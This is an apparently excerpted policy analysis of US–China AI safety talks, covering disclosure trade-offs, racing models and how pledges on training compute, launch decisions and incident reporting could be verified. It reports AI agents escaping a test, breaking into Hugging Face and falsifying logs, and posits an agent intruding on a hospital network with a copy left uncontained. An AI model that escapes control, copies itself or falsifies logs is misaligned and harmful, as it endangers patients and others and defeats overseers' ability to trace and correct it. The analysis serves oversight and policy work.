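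Journalists have given conflicting accounts of the article. Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* presents it as a warning about "runaway AI capabilities" and quotes an unnamed US official who thought it accurately reflected private thinking in Beijing. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) instead contrasts Chen's fears for Party rule with American fears of AI escaping control. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) also finds that Chen sees the risks mainly as matters of political control and foreign rivalry. The fuller summaries of the article support Infobae's and Business Standard's reading.

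Chen had certainly learned some facts, since he named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as threats to Chinese infrastructure. But he interpreted them in terms of his ministry's longstanding goal of protecting the Party from its enemies. The regulator's experts, writing in the same week, worried about dangers from the AI systems themselves. Beliefs about AI risk in Beijing therefore vary by ministry. If a dialogue includes only one ministry, what its officials learn may not reach the others.

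Other evidence suggests that the new concern ranks low. AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*, says Chinese leaders do not see AI as an existential threat. Because their compute is limited, Chinese companies expect AI to be a long way from improving itself beyond human control. Chan also told the Los Angeles Times that China is growing more concerned about loss of control, which is consistent with his other statement if the concern was very small to begin with.

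China's conduct has changed somewhat. The May rules require developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by AI agents, and China is drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. These measures burden domestic companies, so they are stronger evidence of changed beliefs than a speech. However, Sheehan says in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that the overwhelming majority of companies' compliance work still concerns content, such as political speech. Concordia AI found that five of ten leading developers had reported safety evaluations, but without an earlier count for comparison, this doesn't show whether companies are doing more.

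### What changed minds in Washington

It is easier to tell whether dialogue changed American officials' views, because those views shifted before the new dialogue began. Gewirtz recalls that Vice President JD Vance and others openly mocked AI safety early in Trump's second term. When Xi told Trump in late 2025 that the two countries had good prospects for cooperation on AI, the US side did not acknowledge that they had discussed it, according to AI Safety in China. By May 2026, Sheehan had the impression that Washington was the side pushing for talks.

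In between, Anthropic had briefed the administration on its Mythos model and what it could do to computer systems. The policy analyst Dean Ball soon described a "de facto involuntary licensing" regime for frontier models, although the administration had promised the opposite. Officials learned about the model from an American company and did not need talks with China to do so.

The summer's agent incidents made some officials more concerned about AI risk, but did not convince everyone. The Los Angeles Times reported in September that parts of the administration had come to support a loose federal framework for releasing advanced models, while Trump was calling the growing concern about AI a "hoax". An incident can put a risk on the agenda, but someone still has to explain what caused it and what would prevent another. Technical talks could do more good after an incident than in a quiet year,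 provided the experts already know one another.

American language has changed too. Bessent sounded rather like Xi in November when he spoke of keeping "human judgment firmly in command", as The Straits Times reported. But the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force since 2012. Each government can draw the shared phrase from its own existing policy documents, which makes a joint statement easier to write but much weaker evidence that either side has learned anything.

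### How to tell dialogue from events

A better test would compare officials who attend the talks with similar officials who don't. Suppose both groups rate the danger of losing control of AI at 4 out of 10 before a round of talks. After the round and a major incident that follows it, attendees rate the danger at 7 and the others at 6. The incident, or something else that affected everyone, accounts for 2 points. The dialogue accounts for at most 1, but if only attendees were surveyed, all 3 points would be attributed to it. Even 1 point may be too high, because governments tend to send people who are already interested.

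Investigators could also look for ideas that officials probably learned only from the talks. If an American expert described an unpublished testing method in a closed session and a Chinese standards body adopted it a year later, the session would be the most likely source. A phrase as common as "human control" would not help, because officials could have picked it up elsewhere.

China may soon provide a natural experiment. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the American think tank IAPS that a Chinese company will match Mythos by February 2027. If Beijing orders tests for dangerous autonomous behaviour before then, its officials will have learned from other people's experience, through talks or the news. If it waits until a Chinese model causes trouble at home, that will be another case of officials learning from events.

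Most of the records that could answer the question are closed or do not exist. Evangelista could use Soviet archives only because the Soviet Union had collapsed. For the Geneva talks, the useful records would be the reports each delegation sent home and any sign that the framework's drafters read them. Successive drafts of the frameworks would show when the loss-of-control passages were added and who asked for them. Someone in Washington knows which officials changed their minds after the Mythos briefings and which had changed them earlier.

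Interviews are the practical alternative. After the 2025 framework appeared, Sheehan asked some of the people involved what the new safety passages meant. They said the issue was on the agenda but they did not yet know what they thought about it. By this account, which is about the best direct evidence available, officials had learned of a risk but had not yet decided that avoiding it was in their interest. Interviewing the same people again after the third edition, along with officials who sat in on the September 2026 round, would be an inexpensive way to find out whether they have decided since.

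## Deciding what to disclose

Officials can learn from a dialogue only if the other side tells them something new. But information that helps a safety team may also help a competitor catch up or show an intelligence service where to look. Before its experts attend a meeting or its duty officer sends a warning, each government therefore has to decide how much to disclose.

### How talks leak information

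*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of leak. Participants may pass on knowledge of how to build more dangerous AI systems, or reveal how capable their country's systems already are. Technical knowledge can leak even when participants discuss only safety. An engineer who explains how her team keeps a model on task is also explaining how to make it more useful, including to an army.

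Delegates can inadvertently reveal AI capabilities without sharing any technical detail. If one delegation spends most of its time on AI-enabled cyberattacks, the other may conclude that it has seen a model get better at them. The other side may make similar guesses if it hears that a developer has begun testing for a particular danger or has suddenly tightened its security. Guest and Williams point out that these guesses may be wrong. A wrong guess could do more harm than an accurate leak, since the side that made it might race to match a capability that doesn't exist.

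Questions and requests also reveal information. Brookings reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. The request suggested that the think tank had no comparable Chinese model to study, which was already well known. But if a Chinese expert asked how to stop a model from copying its own parameters, the Americans could reasonably wonder whether Chinese testers had just seen a model do so.

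Admitting a weakness is more obviously risky, because an official who explains that the AI systems in a power grid are easy to fool has shown a rival what to attack. An incident report may reveal several sensitive things at once, including what a model managed to do, which defences failed and how long its developer took to notice.

Visits and personal contacts can also help intelligence services. Delegates take phones and laptops abroad, and someone they meet at a conference dinner may keep in touch for years. Guest and Williams leave this risk out of their analysis and say they would welcome research on it. Intelligence agencies also have a legitimate interest in the talks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists the US National Security Agency and China's Ministry of State Security among the bodies involved in governing frontier AI.

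Governments can spy on each other without holding talks, though. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites an estimate that espionage probably sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. The relevant risk is the extra access that talks provide. This is probably small when a few officials meet in a hotel, but it would be much larger if engineers visited each other's data centres.

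Both sides can learn in all these ways, which is a reason to attend. About two weeks before the May 2026 summit, three American researchers travelled to China to argue that loss of control was a serious risk. Their account, *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026), says they also listened to how their counterparts were approaching the problem and concluded that there was a basis for structured dialogue. If they had only read Chinese policy documents at home, they could not have asked the people who write and read them what the documents meant.

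American experts have more technical knowledge to give away than Chinese experts, but the US government may have more to learn about its rival's real position, since China's computing infrastructure is hard to see from outside.

### Whether knowing a rival's strength makes a race safer

A leak can harm one country without making an AI disaster more likely. Whether it also raises the risk for everyone depends on how rivals behave once they know how close they are. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, studied this with a simple model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. They made these assumptions:

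- Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. The letter *e* stands for enmity. When it is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

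A high μ means that capability matters more than cutting corners. The table applies their formulas to two teams, with values chosen for illustration.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster: *e* = 1, μ = 2 | *e* = 1, μ = 4 | *e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 8% | 78% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 23% | 67% |

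Ignorance is safest because a team that knows nothing can't tell whether reducing safety would change the result. With enmity at 1 and μ at 4, cutting safety from 1 to 0.9 raises a team's chance of winning by about 2.5 percentage points, but it raises the chance that the team causes a disaster by about 5 points, so the cut isn't worthwhile.

A team that knows only its own capability will cut corners if it is weak. But a weak team usually wins only when its rival is weak too, and that becomes rare as μ rises. When both capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever the other team is close behind, even if both are strong. Close races are more common than races between two weak teams, so public knowledge is more dangerous in the middle column.

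The exception is the last column, where public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, although complete ignorance is still safest. Teams with low enmity mind losing less, so the team behind gives up sooner and the leader can take more safety precautions with the same lead.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are two states' scores, the first state wins with probability

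P = 1 / (1 + e^−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)),

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.1, the state ahead has a 55 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 2 and an 88 per cent chance if *m* is 20.

Public knowledge has two opposite effects in this model. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut corners on safety to get ahead. When *m* is high, a small sacrifice of safety can decide a close race, so public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. When *m* is low, the same sacrifice gains very little, so even close rivals stay careful and public knowledge is safer. In one of the paper's examples, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous of the two when *m* rises above about 6.

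Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with Cold War history. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented this race. In the case of the Sputnik satellite, disclosure sped up the race. The public launch showed Washington that the Soviets were ahead in a close race, and President Eisenhower then accelerated the American programme. These cases help explain the model but do not test it, because they were chosen as illustrations and both governments had other reasons to act.

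It is unclear how decisive a lead in AI would be. Chinese models have trailed American ones by months without either country gaining a permanent advantage, which suggests that small leads have not been decisive so far. But some officials believe that whoever automates AI research first will stay ahead. Learning that a rival is two months behind rather than eight could persuade those officials to shorten safety tests.

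Guest and Williams note that both models rely on strong assumptions, such as treating each developer as a single actor that calculates its expected gains. They consider national security a firmer reason for caution than any effect on racing. A more important limitation for the talks is that the states in these models learn about capability but already know how precautions affect the risk of disaster. The results therefore do not imply that it is dangerous to share evidence about why an AI agent escaped a test.

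*Racing to Ruin* (2026) examines information about rivals' conduct. In its model, companies facing a high risk of disaster would prefer to stop if their rivals stopped, but when they can't see clearly whether rivals have done so, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the others to quit. Together, the models suggest that governments should be more willing to share evidence of danger and of their own precautions than exact information about how advanced their best unreleased AI systems are.

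### Which kinds of cooperation give least away

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) compares four areas of research. Verification research develops ways to prove claims about an AI system, such as how much compute a developer used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and best practices, including common definitions of an incident. Infrastructure is shared software or computers for safety research. Evaluations test what models can do and how safely they behave.

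For each area, they ask whether cooperation would advance AI capabilities generally, help a rival in particular, expose other sensitive information, or let a hostile participant do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

| Area | Advances capabilities generally | Helps a rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
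| Verification research | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that protocols and verification research may be well suited to cooperation between rivals, and that infrastructure and evaluations are harder. They do not rank the areas within each pair, but protocols have the lowest rating in every column, partly because they usually record what both sides already know, so participants also learn less from them. The ratings are their judgements rather than measurements, and do not include the benefits of each area. Researching verification requires less disclosure than using it to check a pledge.

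Evaluations are riskier to disclose because a good tester has to get the best possible performance out of a model. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. A technique like this that helps a tester find out whether a model is dangerous can also help a developer build a better product. A difficult test also gives developers a target.

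Some methods for making models safer have the same problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind those people prefer. This can make the model less likely to give harmful answers, but it also makes it better at following instructions. Guest and Williams add that safety research on how models work internally seems to have helped developers build models that handle longer texts. They expect less spillover from methods for detecting abnormal behaviour, discouraging models from seeking power and keeping several AI systems safe when they interact.

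In the exchange on testing that Bessent expects, experts could explain, without revealing much, who must approve a test, when it takes place and what happens after a failure. The exact questions in a bioweapons test, or the tricks that make a model answer them, are much more sensitive. Both could appear on an agenda as "best practices for testing", so officials need to agree on the level of detail as well as the topic.

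A leading country may still decide that sharing a method is in its own interest. Bucknall and colleagues write that in the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations with the Soviet Union. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons. A method for shutting down a runaway AI agent might also be safe to share if engineers could describe it without describing the model.

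The leading country could also ask for something in return. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a deal in which the lagging country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Such a deal would go well beyond the present talks, but it shows that disclosure can be a bargaining tool as well as a disadvantage.

### A warning about a hospital

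Suppose an AI agent that an American company was testing has entered a hospital network in China, and the American government wants to warn Beijing through the incident channel. A Chinese AI agent in an American hospital network would raise most of the same problems.

| Field and example entry | What the receiver gains | What it costs the sender |
|---|---|---|
| **Time:** entry at 02:10, last activity at 03:40 | A period to search in its records | Reveals how long the sender took to notice |
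| **Affected system:** the hospital's appointment server | A machine to isolate first | Reveals how well the sender can trace the agent |
| **Assurance:** no government body ordered the entry | A reason to delay retaliation | Puts the sender's credibility at risk |
| **Model identity:** an unreleased model from a named company | A clue to the intruder's abilities | Reveals that the model exists |
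| **Method:** a stolen password, then an unknown software flaw | A way to close the hole | Reveals the flaw and the agent's skill |
| **Containment:** main agent stopped, one copy missing | A warning that the danger continues | Admits a loss of control |

Chinese engineers can check the time and affected system against the hospital's records, but the agent may have altered those records. VOA reported that the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The sender should say which records the agent could have changed. Otherwise, if the records don't support the sender's account, the engineers may wrongly conclude that the sender lied.

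The assurance is the hardest entry to make believable. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who finds it unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The other entries can make the assurance more convincing, because a real attacker would want to keep its access to the hospital and would be reluctant to send details that let the defenders shut it out. However, a government could still give up one route in while keeping another.

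A government also has to ask its own cyber units before it can give such an assurance. If it later denies ordering some intrusions but says nothing about others, the other side may treat its silence as a confession. The safest wording covers only the agent and dates in the message and doesn't promise comment on other intrusions.

The sender gives away little by naming a model that is already on sale. If the model is secret, the sender could describe what the agent can do and provide a technical contact without naming the model. China would often give away less than the United States by naming a model, because so many Chinese models are open-weight. American engineers could download the same model and study its behaviour, but they could not tell from the name who had been running it.

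The attack method is the most valuable information for the hospital's defenders and often the most sensitive. American hospitals may use the same software, and someone in China could exploit the flaw before those hospitals repair it. American intelligence agencies may also want to keep using the flaw. Washington could begin by sending instructions to block an address, change passwords or switch off a service, although a skilled engineer can sometimes work out a flaw from the repair. If patients are in danger, the case for sharing the flaw is strong, and Washington should alert the software's maker at the same time so that hospitals in both countries can fix it.

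The containment entry should disclose that a copy is missing, even though officials will be tempted to leave this out because it is embarrassing. The hospital needs this fact most urgently, and hiding it would make the assurance worthless if the copy attacked again. The entry should also cover whether the agent took patient records and where it sent them.

The sender need not fill in every field at once. It could send the time, affected system and state of containment within an hour, along with an assurance if it has been able to check. Model identity and method could follow once officials know what the defenders need. The reply can leak information too. If the hospital replies that it has no record of the entry, the sender learns that the hospital's monitoring missed an intruder. The receiver should be able to acknowledge a warning without confirming any details.

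The reporting threshold also affects how much each side reveals. Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent getting unauthorised access to a website or other online resource. Kyle Chan expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that entered an appointment server but disrupted nothing would meet Triolo's description but probably not Chan's. A lower threshold gives earlier warnings but reveals how often each country's developers lose track of their agents.

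### Four ways to limit disclosure

A fixed template would let officials settle most questions about what to disclose before an emergency. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, from the think tank IAPS, proposes a simple but formal mechanism for reporting incidents and sharing information. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings with a narrow scope, partly modelled on the maritime safety talks between the two militaries. Those talks never produced a plan for communicating in a crisis, so a template would add something they lacked. The template should include a standard way to withhold an entry, so that officials don't have to invent an excuse each time. An unusual incident may not fit the form, but an incomplete warning is better than one that arrives too late to act on.

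Clearing disclosures before meetings works better for planned discussions. Officials can decide in advance which findings their experts may describe and which questions they may ask, since questions can also reveal sensitive information. But Asia Society finds no single American institution clearly in charge of model evaluation, release decisions or risk talks with China, and describes a similar problem in Beijing. If every agency can veto a statement, experts may arrive with nothing useful to say. Giving them approved subjects and limits, rather than a script, would at least let them answer follow-up questions.

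If neither government wants to show the other its tests, a technical intermediary, such as an institute in a third country, could run both sides' tests and share only the results. Singapore is a plausible host. The participants in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) included people from Shanghai AI Lab and a Chinese government research academy, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Bucknall and colleagues point to early trials of secure computing systems that keep test data private. An intermediary would still learn sensitive facts and become a target for spies, and it would probably be too slow for the first hour of an emergency.

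The most cautious choice is to discuss only published material. Experts could compare public incident reports or agree on what technical terms mean in both languages. Brookings reports that American and Chinese Track II teams saw a need for a shared glossary of AI terms. A glossary would reveal very little and would help officials write a template. But a limit to published material can't work for the incident channel, whose purpose is to report unpublished information. In ordinary meetings, it would exclude the newest evidence of danger, which is often the most useful. A government that wants to share such evidence can sometimes publish it first, so that its own hospitals and companies learn about the danger when its rival does.

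## Deciding how far to rely on a pledge

Once a government has decided what to disclose, it must decide how much to rely on the other side's promises. The other side may cheat. A pledge may also lead the government's own officials to stop watching for trouble or skip precautions they would otherwise have taken. Better monitoring makes cheating harder, while a government can guard against its own complacency whatever the other side does.

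### The case against relying on anyone

Before the September 2026 summit, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, said that, unlike during the nuclear standoff with the Soviet Union, nobody could verify whether China honoured an AI commitment. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," the Associated Press quoted him as saying. The Los Angeles Times reported that other senior US officials shared his doubt.

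The argument is stronger because the American lead is short. In June, Sacks estimated it at six to nine months, in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. If both countries promised to pause, China could wipe out most of that lead by secretly training for another half a year, and the United States could double it the same way.

In May, however, Sacks called conversations with China worthwhile and cited the 2024 Biden–Xi understanding on AI and nuclear weapons as a success, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*. Neither government can verify that understanding, so his example suggests that some pledges are worth having without verification.

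Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, wrote in the National Review that Beijing would be "perfectly happy to watch Washington scare America into slowing itself down", as The Week reported. She argues that Beijing wins whenever fear makes American companies slower, costlier and less willing to experiment. Her argument would hold even if China kept every promise. A pledge could slow American companies further by persuading Americans that China was slowing down too.

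Some evidence suggests that people in China are trying to exploit American fears. AEI, a Washington think tank, describes an influence operation from China that tried to amplify worries about data centres and energy prices. But OpenAI, which reported the operation, found no sign that it had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. The Trump administration was alarmed by American models rather than by anything Beijing did.

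Beijing argues in turn that safety talk serves to contain China. Chinese officials can point to a September essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slowing AI development for safety's sake and for keeping the chip restrictions that hold China back. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his remarks "packed with containment provisions". Amodei does not speak for Washington, but two months later the US government combined safety talks with new chip controls. If China accepted limits on those terms, keeping its word could help lock in its position behind the United States.

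### China's promises on hacking and trade

Each government can hold the other's record against it. In September 2015, Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying on governments and armies.

The best public measurement of what followed is *Redline Drawn* (2016) by the security company FireEye, which covers 262 successful break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups that the company thought were working from China or for Chinese interests. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* reports more than 70 of these break-ins in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that China appeared to be keeping its pledge.

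Nearly half of that fall came before the pledge, however. FireEye's analysts pointed to earlier causes, including Xi's drive to bring military hacking units under central control and stop officers from using state resources for their own ends. The United States had also increased its pressure, indicting five Chinese military officers for commercial hacking in May 2014.

The accord may still have contributed. Lawfare, describing FireEye's chart, notes that the monthly count had dropped below ten by the autumn of 2015, so the fall was steepest around the time of the agreement. FireEye suggested that hackers might have held back to avoid embarrassing Xi during his visit to Washington, but that would not explain why the numbers stayed low after he went home. However, in the weeks before the visit, newspapers reported that Obama was preparing sanctions. The promise and the threat came too close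 together for anyone to separate their effects using these figures.

FireEye could also count only the break-ins it detected, mostly among its customers, so it could have mistaken hackers who had become harder to detect for hackers who had stopped. At least 13 groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the accord. Some sought navigation software, which has both military and commercial uses. An investigator who proved the theft would still have had to prove a commercial purpose, and Kimmel notes that neither government trusts the other to judge intent.

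American prosecutors believe the restraint did not last. In December 2018 they charged two Chinese men with working in association with China's Ministry of State Security on a long hacking campaign against technology companies. A senior Justice Department official said the conduct violated China's commitment. Beijing denied the accusation, and the men have not stood trial. By April 2026 the accusations extended to AI. In written testimony to a House committee, Yusuf Mahmood alleged an "illicit, state-backed campaign to extract and steal American AI technology".

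China's purchases under the 2020 trade deal are easier to judge. China promised to buy $502.4 billion of American goods and services over two years, at least $200 billion more than it would have at 2017 levels. It bought $288.8 billion, or 57 per cent of what it had promised, according to figures from the economist Chad Bown that The Jakarta Post (2022) reported. Even that percentage overstates how far China kept its promise, because most of the target was trade that already existed. Two years of purchases at 2017 levels would have come to about $302 billion, so China bought none of the promised increase.

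Bown blames the target as well as China. He told The Diplomat (2022) that the target was unrealistic from the start, because Boeing's 737 MAX was grounded and tariffs were already depressing car exports. The pandemic followed within weeks of the signing. The schedule also required China's additional purchases to be over 60 per cent higher in 2021 than in 2020, as Bown explains in WITA's *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports*, so China could not catch up after a poor first year.

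China kept its promise on fentanyl-type drugs, which required only a regulation. The purchases, however, depended on thousands of companies, and the cyber accord depended on what hackers intended.

### America's reversals

China has seen the United States abandon an agreement they had both joined, the 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. He has also taken the United States out of the Paris climate agreement twice, with Biden rejoining in between.

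AI policy has changed in the same way. In 2023 Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. ChinaTalk's *Just Count the Server Racks* recounts how his administration also withdrew Biden's rules on the worldwide spread of AI chips, then announced a deal to sell large numbers of the chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The administration tightened controls again in November 2026. None of these steps broke a promise to China, but a Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask how long any American AI policy will last.

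American withdrawals are public, so the other side knows at once that the deal is over and can respond, whereas a secret violation may give the cheater years of advantage. But verification does not protect against withdrawal. If China slowed its laboratories for ten years in exchange for American restraint, it would depend on the winners of the 2028 and 2032 elections to keep the deal. Both countries would be safer trading smaller steps that bring benefits within a year or two.

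### Cheating behind the bioweapons treaty

The Soviet Union is the best-known example of a government cheating on a pledge on a large scale. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons. It then expanded its germ weapons programme, partly through a network of nominally civilian institutes called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme.

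In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the truth, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

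The convention had no inspectors. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. The Soviet Union therefore faced a low risk of detection and almost no formal penalty.

Yet the United States had given up its germ weapons without relying on Moscow's promise. President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, three years before the treaty, partly because the country had nuclear weapons and saw little use for biological ones. That decision still made sense after the Soviet cheating came to light. Trusting Moscow would have done real damage only if officials had prepared less well for an attack because they believed the treaty had made one unlikely.

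### How much detection is enough

A government does not need certain detection to deter cheating. Let *p* be the chance of detection, *F* the penalty if it happens and *G* the gain if it doesn't. A government that weighs only these things will comply when

*pF* ≥ (1 − *p*)*G*, which means *p* ≥ *G* / (*G* + *F*).

If the gain is 10 and the penalty is 40, the chance of detection must reach 10/50, or 20 per cent. At that point the expected penalty and the expected gain are both 8. The table shows the required chance of detection for other invented values.

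| Situation | Gain | Penalty | Minimum chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Cheating might secure a lasting lead | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| The other side is unlikely to punish much | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| Cheating brings no benefit | 0 | 40 | 0% |

The formula assumes that a cheating government loses its gain when it is caught. That is doubtful for AI, since the government can keep a model it trained in secret. If it does, the expected penalty, *pF*, must be at least *G*, and the required chance of detection in the starting example rises to 25 per cent. A penalty below 10 would then deter nobody, even if detection were certain. The trade deal shows the problem with weak penalties. Anyone could see the shortfall in the trade statistics, but Washington imposed no new tariffs for it at the time.

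Monitors are also more likely to discover a violation the longer it lasts. If they have a 2 per cent chance of discovering it each month, they have about a 21 per cent chance over a year but only 6 per cent over three months. A weapons programme that lasts for decades gives them many chances, while a training run may last only three months.

Arms control researchers sometimes assume that cheating always carries some risk of exposure. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), a model of covert nuclear programmes, assumes that this risk is at least 10 per cent. If cheating brought a gain of 10, that minimum risk would deter it only if the penalty were at least 90. The figure is also an assumption about nuclear work, and there is no obvious reason why hidden AI training should be as easy to find.

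### Why a training limit is hard to check

Governments have the largest incentive to cheat on a limit on training. A government that expects the first self-improving AI to secure a lasting lead will see the gain from cheating as closer to 160 than to 10.

To enforce a limit, inspectors would have to watch known data centres, track new chips from the factory and find any chips a government had hidden. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that hidden chips are the weak point. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. A data centre with 1,000 has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container.

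Those figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be hard to hide. They do not estimate the chance of detection, so we cannot tell whether it would reach 20 per cent. Their 10,000 figure rests on a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

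Published proposals for capping a single training run range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The next table gives estimates of how long a hidden site would need to reach each cap, assuming every chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Cap on one training run | 10,000 hidden H100-equivalents | 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 29 days | 3 days |
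| 10²⁷ operations | 8 years | 10 months |

A low cap on training compute would cover more of the dangerous models, but a cheater could break it within days at a site that satellites might miss. A high cap is much easier to enforce, but it would allow models as capable as some that already worry both governments. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap.

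Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also warn that several sites with about 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large training run. They prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret buildings. That is practical while a few companies dominate production, but it would require inspectors in Chinese factories, including those of Huawei's suppliers.

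Researchers have made some progress on checking what known chips are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent methods:

- security features built into the chips;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power chips use;
- protected channels for whistleblowers;
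- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence work.

The methods that rely on people are closest to ready. Until engineers have built and tested better versions of the technical ones, a determined government could probably get around them. Nobody knows how well whistleblowing would work, since it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. The Soviet programme employed thousands of people who knew enough to expose it, yet its scale stayed hidden until a defector revealed it 17 years after the treaty.

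Physical access can make up for missing technology. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately. But they assume strong political support, and neither government has offered to let the other's inspectors in. Sacks is therefore right that the two countries cannot verify a training limit today, but the reason is political as well as technical.

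### Why a launch pledge can hold without inspectors

A promise to keep humans in charge of launch decisions is almost impossible to check from outside. The relevant software runs inside military command systems, and satellite images cannot show whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or simply approved it.

The difficulty of detecting cheating matters less for nuclear weapons, because leaders have strong reasons of their own not to let a machine start a nuclear war and would gain little by cheating. If the penalty for being caught is 40 times the gain from cheating, a detection chance of about 2.4 per cent is enough to deter it. If there is no gain, no outside monitoring is needed. One exception is a government that fears a first strike could kill its leaders. The Soviet Union built the Perimeter system to make sure it could retaliate in that case, though by most accounts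 people kept the final decision.

The temptation to break a pledge is greater in conventional war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. American commanders have the same reason to value speed. Both militaries therefore have a real incentive to break the broadest version of the November 2026 understanding, which covers "any military decisions". Because there is also very little chance of either being caught, neither should plan on the other keeping it.

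### Why incident reports are easier to check

A duty to report incidents is easier to enforce when the damage crosses a border, because the victim may discover it on its own. Hugging Face noticed the July 2026 attack before OpenAI knew that its agents had escaped. Suppose a government gains 5 points by avoiding embarrassment if an incident stays hidden, and loses 10 points in trust if it is exposed. Hiding the incident then stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 33 per cent. The chance of detecting a cross-border attack might plausibly be that high, provided investigators can trace the attack to the right country.

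If an AI system escapes inside a laboratory and harms nobody abroad, only insiders may know. The duty to report should therefore begin with incidents that affect the other country. The Hugging Face case also suggests caution about calling every missing report a violation, since a government can't report what its companies haven't noticed.

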